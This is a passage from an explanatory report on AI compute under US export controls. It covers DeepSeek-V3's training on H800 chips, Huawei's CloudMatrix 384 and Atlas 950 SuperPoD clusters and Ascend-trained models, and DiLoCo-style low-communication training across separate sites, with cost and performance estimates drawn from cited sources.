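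The dates weaken this argument. H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek probably bought its chips before then. Writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, Heim and Huang described October 2023 as the start of the real restrictions and judged that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. The training run therefore tested the 2022 limit on link speed, which did fail but which the government had already replaced. The run provides little evidence about the later rule, because Chinese data centres were still full of chips that companies had bought before it.

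Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s. The best evidence against this is the model's design, an argument CSIS credits to the analyst Ben Thompson. A developer with fast links between its chips would have had little reason to restrict each token to four servers or give up a seventh of each chip's processing units to manage traffic. DeepSeek may still have had H100s for other work.

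The run also used no Chinese chips, so it did not show that China could do without Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers had used Western hardware for more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

DeepSeek-V3's low training cost roughly fit an existing trend. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was behind the American models by another factor of two. A model of its quality should then have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million,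 an eighth would be $3.75 million, somewhat less than DeepSeek reported. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was campaigning for stricter controls, but his argument does not depend on doubting DeepSeek's figures.

It is harder to tell whether scarcity caused the innovation. CSIS objects that every leading laboratory was already trying to use less compute, and that High-Flyer had cared about efficiency before the controls existed. The four-server limit and the effort to hide communication were responses to slow connections, and they recovered speed that faster links would have provided anyway. But the mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention memory save work on any chip. They account for most of DeepSeek's advantage over Llama, and a company with unlimited H100s would have wanted them too. To support its claim, Brookings would need evidence that DeepSeek would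 have neglected these methods with more hardware, and the article offers none.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters. Heim and Huang distinguish between an "access effect", where efficiency lets small developers reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", where it lets large developers build better models. Publication doesn't change the ratio of total compute between the United States and China, but its effect on the gap in model capability depends on whether the leaders gain as much from the improvement as their followers do. Amodei expected the leaders to put the savings into better models straight away.

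In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Liang also said that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much compute for the same result. CSIS attributes this gap to using H800s instead of H100s. But in the longer quotation in Heim and Huang's article, Liang attributes a factor of two to less efficient use of data, which the H800's slower links would not explain. Liang made both remarks before DeepSeek-V3, so they do not show how much of the shortfall its methods removed.

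### Serving the model

The chip shortage became clearer after the release, when DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is a far more likely cause. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60% to 80% of their compute to run models for users. They argue that export controls can restrict this work, and a country's AI industry as a whole, more easily than a single training run.

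Connections between servers also limit how fast each user gets an answer. DeepSeek spread the decode step over 144 H800s in 18 servers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running the same models on Huawei's chips. In an idealised calculation, Zhao and colleagues assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending the data to nine experts and back at 50 GB/s takes 121 microseconds. With two batches taking turns, each layer needs twice that:

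2 × 121 microseconds × 61 layers ≈ 14.8 milliseconds per token,

or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where every chip can send 900 GB/s to the others, the same calculation gives about 1,200. Neither figure includes the delays of a real system, but the difference is large. Training can hide slow communication behind other work because there is always another batch to process. A user waiting for the next token gains nothing from that.

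### The run compared with frontier models of 2026

DeepSeek-V3's training run was fairly small even when the model was released. Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
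| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 30 |

The last row comes from the December 2026 statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which allows for larger exceptions. During the dispute, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Heim and Huang wrote that the controls would seriously affect Chinese frontier models if the next generation needed 100,000 chips for training. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 32,500 H100s for three months. So far, training runs near the frontier have been within reach of developers with tens of thousands of good chips. The leading companies use their much larger fleets mostly to serve customers and run experiments, where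 Heim and Huang expected the controls to have more effect.

DeepSeek's 2024 cluster of 2,048 H800s would be far too small for such a run. At the same utilisation, it would need four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations and 23 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Fifty thousand H800s could finish the 10²⁶-operation run in about ten weeks, if engineers could keep 25 times as many chips equally busy.

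## Huawei's CloudMatrix and SuperPoD systems: joining many weaker chips

DeepSeek had fast chips with slow links, and its engineers adapted the model and the training schedule to them. Huawei's Ascend chips are themselves much slower than Nvidia's, so the company tries to compensate by joining far more of them into one fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips in a single scale-up domain, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current rack, and Huawei designed the newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD for up to 8,192.

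### Splitting one job across many chips

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a training run, which differ mainly in how often the chips communicate. With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the whole model and works through different text. The groups combine their results only once per training step, or every 20 seconds in DeepSeek-V3's run. With pipeline parallelism, the assembly-line method DeepSeek used, each group sends data only to the next one. An ordinary data-centre network can handle the traffic from both methods.

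Splitting each matrix multiplication across chips (tensor parallelism) or placing a model's experts on different chips (expert parallelism) takes much more communication, because the chips must exchange data in every layer. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, written by Huawei engineers and the AI company SiliconFlow, many operators therefore keep each group of chips within a single server. A larger scale-up domain allows larger groups.

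Inference is easier to divide among chips than training, because separate copies of a model can serve different users without communicating. But the chips that share one copy still have to exchange data in every layer for every new token.

Extra chips speed up the arithmetic but not the communication. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication that cannot overlap with it. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 1 second and the communication still takes 1. The step shrinks from 11 seconds to 2, so the run is 5.5 times faster instead of 10. Communication often gets slower as chips are added, because data has to pass through more switches. Developers can recover some of the loss by processing more text in each step, but beyond some point the extra text improves the model less.

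Breakdowns also become more frequent. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 has a failure about every 53 minutes, and one failed chip can stop all the others until engineers replace it and reload the last saved state. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them to reach the same speed, which makes both problems worse.

### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

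Huawei launched this system in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix 384 is the version that its cloud division rents out. It has 48 servers with eight Ascend 910C chips each, housed in 12 racks, and four more racks hold only switches. Each switch has 48 ports, one for every server. The network is non-blocking, which means all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server, and that the added delay is less than a microsecond. But all 48 ports are in use, so a larger non-blocking system would need switches with more ports or another layer of switches.

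Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that copper cables can carry data this fast across two cabinets at most, so Huawei used optical links. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 18 optical transceivers per chip, or 6,912 in total, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia had announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022, but dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could wait because its chips were fast enough to do well in smaller groups.

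The following figures come from SemiAnalysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. They are specifications, so they show what the hardware could do at full utilisation.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole system** | | | |
| 16-bit speed | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
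| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| **Per chip** | | | |
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.78 PFLOPS | 0.31 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 0.40 |
| Share of system power | 2.0 kW | 1.5 kW | 0.72 |
| **Per kilowatt** | | | |
| 16-bit speed | 1.24 PFLOPS | 0.54 PFLOPS | 0.43 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 0.55 |

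Huawei's system is faster because it has 5.3 times as many chips, each with 31% of the speed:

5.33 × 0.31 ≈ 1.7.

For the same amount of arithmetic, it needs 2.3 times as much power. (The text by Patel and colleagues gives a slightly worse ratio of 2.5.)

The extra electricity is fairly cheap. Nvidia hardware with the same 16-bit speed would draw about 242 kW, which is 317 kW less than CloudMatrix. Over a year, the difference comes to 2,780 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $156,000 at $56 per megawatt-hour, the 2025 price that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions. At $20,000 each, the price that Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT, 384 chips would cost $7.7 million, so the extra power costs about 2% of the chips' price each year. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but has plenty of power, because since about 2011 it has added as much generating capacity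 as the entire US grid has.

Comparing whole systems rather flatters Huawei. Two Nvidia racks provide 360 PFLOPS for 290 kW, although they are separate domains with a much slower connection between them. A better network can raise the share of a country's compute that does useful work, but it does not add chips or increase total compute.

### Measured performance in inference

The best measurements of the system are Huawei's own, from running DeepSeek-R1. Since the 910C lacks FP8, the engineers converted the model to 8-bit integers, and they report about the same accuracy on 16 tests. In decode, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token for each user. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 for each of its H800s. Huawei ran a controlled test with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's number describes its own deployment. Still, the 910C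 did about as well as an H800 at this task, with less than a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip in 2025.

When the engineers allowed only 15 milliseconds per token, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip, and each user received at least 67 tokens per second. DeepSeek calculated that same speed per user as the theoretical maximum for H800s with slow links between servers, and real H800s would not reach it. Huawei's software can also predict more than one token per step, which DeepSeek's calculation did not include, so the network accounts for only part of Huawei's result.

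Spreading the experts widely explains much of this result. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-R1 take up 671 GB. If eight 910Cs hold one copy and serve enough users to keep all the experts in use, each chip must read about 84 GB per decode step, which takes 26 milliseconds at 3.2 TB/s. Huawei instead spread the model over 320 dies (each 910C package contains two) so that every die held a single expert. One expert's share of the parameters is about 2.6 GB, which a die with 1.6 TB/s can read in 1.6 milliseconds. This estimate leaves out attention, the users' KV caches and the time to send tokens to their experts. Sending takes longer when the experts are further apart, but CloudMatrix 384's network keeps that time short.

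### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

In September 2025, Xu announced Huawei's next system, a SuperPoD planned for the last quarter of 2026. It would join 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres, with 1,152 TB of memory and 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8, equivalent to about 4,000 H100s. One SuperPoD would still be too small for a whole frontier training run. At the utilisation of a good H100 cluster, finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take eight of them, connected by a slower network than the one inside each.

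A non-blocking network of this size would be too expensive. At CloudMatrix 384's rate of 18 optical transceivers per chip, 8,192 chips would need about 147,000, plus any needed for an additional layer of switches. According to Epoch AI, Huawei instead arranges the links in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a unit of 1,024 chips, and eight of these units in a full SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip must cross several shared links, any of which may be congested.

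Huawei's advertised bandwidth therefore doesn't measure the same thing as Nvidia's. Huawei gives 2 TB/s per chip, which Epoch AI takes to count both directions, so each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network. How much of that data reaches a chip on the other side depends on the capacity of the links between them. If all 4,096 chips in one half of the SuperPoD sent data to the other half at full speed, the links between the halves would have to carry 4,096 TB/s. If those links could carry only a tenth of that, each chip would get about 100 GB/s, the same as an Nvidia chip sending data to another rack.

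Engineers call the capacity between the halves the bisection bandwidth, and Huawei has not published it. Xu compared total interconnect bandwidth instead and put the SuperPoD 62 times ahead of Nvidia's coming rack. That total simply adds up what the chips can send and receive, and would be the same however narrow the links in the middle were. (Google also joins 9,216 of its own chips in a network where distance matters, so such a design can work for a company that writes its software to fit.)

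The best use for so many chips is work that can keep its heavy data traffic local. Epoch AI's example is running a mixture-of-experts model with its experts spread across many chips. Adding chips gives the model more memory and leaves each chip with fewer experts to run. Huawei reports that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are two bytes long. If so, the rate at which a chip can send messages matters more than the bandwidth of its links. But a few large messages can still carry most of the data, and DeepSeek's engineers treated bandwidth as the limit on their H800s.

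Existing models also have too few experts to fill the system. DeepSeek-R1 needed 160 chips at one expert per die, and Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of 2026 with 896 experts per layer, would need 448. Both fit inside a single unit of 1,024 chips. Operators could fill the rest of the SuperPoD with more copies of the model, but these exchange little data with each other, so they hardly need such fast links.

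Huawei itself expects its systems to lose some efficiency as they grow. The planned Atlas 960 SuperPoD has 3.75 times the FP8 speed of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, but Xu expected it to train only 3.2 times as fast, at 15.9 million tokens per second against 4.91 million. He did not say which model these figures were for.

The machines so far have been smaller. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD that Huawei presented in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to the Russian news report *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026). The first cluster built on Ascend 950DT chips started operating in November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, fewer than a full SuperPoD contains.

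In September 2026 Huawei announced that customers were using its Ascend 950 systems commercially and that it had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems, up from about 300 a year earlier. If all the 910C systems are full-sized, they contain at least 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100e by 16-bit speed. At the same event Huawei presented a system with 4,096 Ascend 960s, far fewer than the 15,488 in its earlier plan. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 consumes. Optics clearly account for a good part of the power that Huawei's approach uses.

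### Models trained on Ascend chips

Training has gone less well than inference. DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. There is no public account of what went wrong, so it is unclear whether the chips, the links between them or the software were at fault.

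DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its 950 systems would support V4, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but none of these statements specified which stage of training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) examines what the hardware could have done. It relies partly on a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, in which Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series.

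They estimate that this many Ascends could process between 3.1 and 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger version of V4, or 11 to 17 trillion with mostly the smaller one. DeepSeek's paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips could also have handled much of the post-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating possible answers, and separate copies of the model can do this without waiting for each other. Pretraining, by contrast, needs the whole cluster to stay synchronised, and there is no good evidence that DeepSeek used Ascends for it.

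A stronger case comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In June 2026 it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token and learned from about 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Meituan reports that errors never forced the run back to an earlier saved state. It organised the chips in groups of up to 48 machines, with fast links inside each group, and says this made training about 30% faster. It has not published the utilisation, the failure rate or the length of the run.

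Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find the account plausible. Meituan described chips with less memory than the H800's 80 GB, which rules out the 910C and the 950s and points to the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for training its own Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends, and allow for time lost to failures. On these assumptions, the run would have taken 1.7 million chip-days, or about five weeks on 50,000 chips. Each chip would have performed about 68 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800.

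Independent tests place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. Its "domestic" chips may have been designed in China but made elsewhere. By April 2025, the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and 910C, and Patel and colleagues report that every sample contained silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan. If LongCat's chips came from the same supply, the run shows that Chinese engineers can train a large model without Nvidia but leaves open whether Chinese factories can supply the hardware.

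How many Ascends it takes to replace one Nvidia chip depends on the task. These are the estimates by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham for one GB300, the server version of the B300:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic and delivered inference | 3 to 5 |
| Delivered frontier training | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio of four to one is therefore reasonable for inference but too generous for training. The authors also estimate that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while a 910C uses three times as much. A 950DT system may therefore need no extra power for inference, but nobody has published measurements of a large one to confirm this.

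They estimate that a training run on the scale of Kimi K3 uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the Ascend cluster about 200 days, or 100 days with twice as many chips and no further loss of efficiency. This is slow but feasible. Supplying the compute for the rest of development is harder, since the final run may account for a fifth or less of what a laboratory uses to develop a model.

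### CANN and the preference for Nvidia

Programs run on Huawei's chips through CANN, the company's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. CANN translates models written in standard frameworks such as PyTorch into instructions for the chip, and provides ready-made routines for common calculations and for communication between chips. Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* says that developers can switch with minimal changes to their code and get close to the chip's peak speed. The failure of R2 and the 30% utilisation on Pangu Ultra are hard to reconcile with that, although 30% is not far below the 39% that DeepSeek reached on H800s. The loss in speed seems modest once Huawei's own specialists have tuned a run, and the larger difficulty may be getting an outside laboratory's new model to train at all.

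Epoch AI describes how Huawei's systems could improve. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading laboratories pushed it to its limits and reported the faults they found, and Nvidia then fixed both the software and the next chips. Export controls now give Chinese laboratories a reason to do the same for Huawei. They are short of compute, so they gain a lot from every improvement, and because they often publish their models, they may share more about their designs than American companies would.

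Huawei's Xu promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, after customers using DeepSeek's models raised many problems with Ascend. Huawei also gave the 950 hardware support for the programming style that CUDA uses, which takes up chip area. In 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its computing libraries, so developers can use the same Python interface for Huawei and Nvidia chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Nvidia warned investors in August that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and developers.

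However, Chinese laboratories still seem to choose Nvidia for their most important work. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham judge that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Analysts cited in AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) also say that training in China still often depends on American chips. This slows the improvement of CANN, because CANN is weakest in pretraining, where Huawei most needs demanding users.

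Sales figures do not settle the question, because a high market share for Huawei in China would mostly reflect what customers are able to buy. Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia there by the data Huawei could collect, but he gave no numbers. Huxiu notes that Nvidia could sell only small quantities of its H200 in China under licence, worth less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and that it did not sell all the chips it had permission to sell. Nvidia attributes its difficulties to the need for approval from both governments.

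## DiLoCo: training one model across separate sites

Huawei's large systems depend on fast links between chips in one building. A developer with chips in several cities has only ordinary network connections between them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method for training a model over such connections. Sites using it exchange data hundreds of times less often than usual. If such methods work at full scale, the size of a training run will depend on the total compute a developer can gather rather than on its largest single cluster.

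### The traffic of ordinary training

In data-parallel training, each site uses its own text to calculate a gradient at every step. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The sites average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical.

A gradient has one number for every parameter. With 32-bit numbers, and counting both sending and receiving, each site of a 10-billion-parameter run has to move

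2 × 10 billion × 32 bits = 640 gigabits, or 80 GB,

at every step. This is the formula in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which takes 60 megabits per second (Mbps) as a typical upload speed for a home connection. One exchange would then last about three hours, and a run of 100,000 steps would spend 34 years on communication.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, over the internet in 2024. Each training step needed about 23 seconds of calculation. To exchange full gradients in the same time, each site would need a connection of 28 gigabits per second (Gbps). A single Nvidia chip in a data centre can send 800 Gbps out of its rack, but most internet connections are far slower than 28 Gbps.

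### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted a method that other researchers had designed for training on mobile phones. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes) for language models.
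3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference, Δᵢ, records how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these differences to get Δ.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and every site copies the result and begins the next round.

The simplest outer step is θ − Δ, which just averages the sites' parameters. This performed poorly in the experiments. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past changes:

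v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v)

Changes that recur from round to round build up, while those that keep reversing mostly cancel out. If every round produced the same Δ, the model would eventually move by 7Δ per round.

With H = 500, the sites in the 10-billion-parameter example would need an average of 28 Gbps ÷ 500 = 56 Mbps, which just fits the home connection.

### The first experiment

Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps, then divided the work among eight workers for another 64,000. The workers synchronised every 500 steps, 128 times in all. To make the test harder, the researchers gave each worker a different kind of web text. The results are in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

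| Method | Compute | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, eight times the text per step | 8× | 1× | every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than data-parallel training with the same compute and time. However, the team tuned only DiLoCo's outer optimiser and left the other settings unchanged, so the data-parallel run may have done better with its own tuning. A single worker that used the same compute but took eight times as long did better than both. Splitting the work therefore saved time but used the compute less efficiently.

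DiLoCo tolerated poor connections well. When half of the workers' updates failed to arrive, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### The cost of adding sites

In those tests, runs with more workers also trained on more text. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of splitting the training by dividing a fixed amount of text among sites that synchronised every 30 steps. With eight sites, prediction error was 3.9% higher than with data-parallel training for a 35-million-parameter model and 1.1% higher for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. With two sites, DiLoCo's error was slightly lower than that of data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters, and it was also lower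 in runs with 4 and 10 billion.

A difference of 1% in prediction error is more expensive than it sounds. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight costs as much quality as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, 10,000 sites would need

1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a single cluster. By the same rule, 100,000 chips spread over ten sites would do the work of about 64,000 in one place. That is a real loss, but a tolerable one for a developer who cannot put all the chips together. It may also be too pessimistic for large models, since the penalty shrank as the models grew.

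### Spreading out the exchanges

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but leaves each exchange as large as before. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes synchronising while their chips sat idle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that splits the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times. Training continues during each transfer, so the updated fragment arrives a few steps late, but this has little effect on quality. It also sends 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that these changes together cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100.

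All the sites still had to keep the same pace. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). After every step, each site sends one of 24 fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program needs a fragment from only one site to proceed but waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site breaks down, the others continue without it, and it can rejoin later.

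The team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data-parallel training spent 27% of the cluster's time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue without the failed parts. Training across eight decoupled sites raised this to 88%.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method over real long-distance links, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for data-parallel training. Models trained with the method scored an average of 64.1% on benchmarks, negligibly below the 64.4% for data-parallel training.

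Not every team using DiLoCo has matched the quality of data-parallel training. The Google researchers cite *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse on a small open-source model. They also found that further training does not repair a model that falls behind during pretraining.

### The largest runs so far

The largest known training run over the internet produced the model Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part, and software checked whether each participant's update reduced the model's error. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, so the run used roughly 135 to 160 B200s at a time, or somewhat more, because some participants brought extra chips. The earlier INTELLECT-1 run used up to 112 H100s.

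| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 ÷ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |

Covenant-72B took about a seventh of the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and less than 0.5% of the 10²⁶ FLOP of a near-frontier run. (Consilience used a different method, which compresses the update at every step. Douillard gives no token count for Google's 12-billion-parameter model, so its compute is unknown.)

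Covenant's participants saved traffic by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in an update. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position:

64 × 14 bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter,

or 146 times less than 32 bits. The Decoupled DiLoCo team, by contrast, found that 2-bit updates raised the model's error by 32%. The likely reason for the difference is that Covenant's participants kept whatever they had not sent and added it to their next update.

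Lidin and colleagues report that participants calculated for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds on everything else, so their chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they assume. An update for the whole model is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Each participant also had to download the others' updates at 500 Mbps, which would bring the total transfer time to about 11 minutes. Either the real connections were faster or the chips were calculating only about two thirds of the time.

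The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in 2023 on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues note that the training data differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distributed training. The result does show that a run of this kind can produce a sound model. That had been in doubt because Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

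Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the thousandfold difference would disappear in

ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI doubts that independent networks can collect enough chips to train a frontier model. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins on people's own computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the training compute of GPT-4. A company that owns several large data centres does not have this problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run spread over a dozen sites, but concludes that developers will probably build much larger single sites first.

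### Memory, slow chips and untested scale

Each DiLoCo site must hold the whole model in memory and update it. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters, gradients and optimiser state. Covenant-72B therefore took up about 1.15 TB, most of the 1.5 TB in eight B200s. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 10.7 TB, or at least 134 H800s at every site. The memory requirement rules out home computers and very small clusters, but not a data centre with thousands of chips.

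Some researchers divide the model itself among the sites. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), 16 separate chips, each with 48 GB of memory, trained a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and no chip had to update all of it. The company Pluralis gave each site a few layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and compressed the data that passed between them. Both models are far smaller than Covenant-72B.

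Chips of different speeds cause another difficulty. Decoupled DiLoCo combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest, and added random variation. Useful work fell to 84% when every site waited for the slowest. Letting the central program go ahead with whichever site was ready raised it to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the brief wait restored the score to 37.0% with no loss of working time. A Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip can differ in speed by much more than 18%, and nobody has published a test with such a mixture.

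In another approach, called gossip, each site exchanges updates with a few others instead of averaging across all of them. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) reports results competitive with DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports much less waiting on slow connections, in tests on models with up to about a billion parameters. The method in *SPICE* (2026) sends fewer values to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of model copies grows.

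Bandwidth should not prevent much larger runs between data centres. If several sites trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, with the same 20-second steps, and synchronised every 24 steps with 4-bit numbers, each would need

2 × 671 billion × 4 bits ÷ (24 × 20 seconds) ≈ 11 Gbps,

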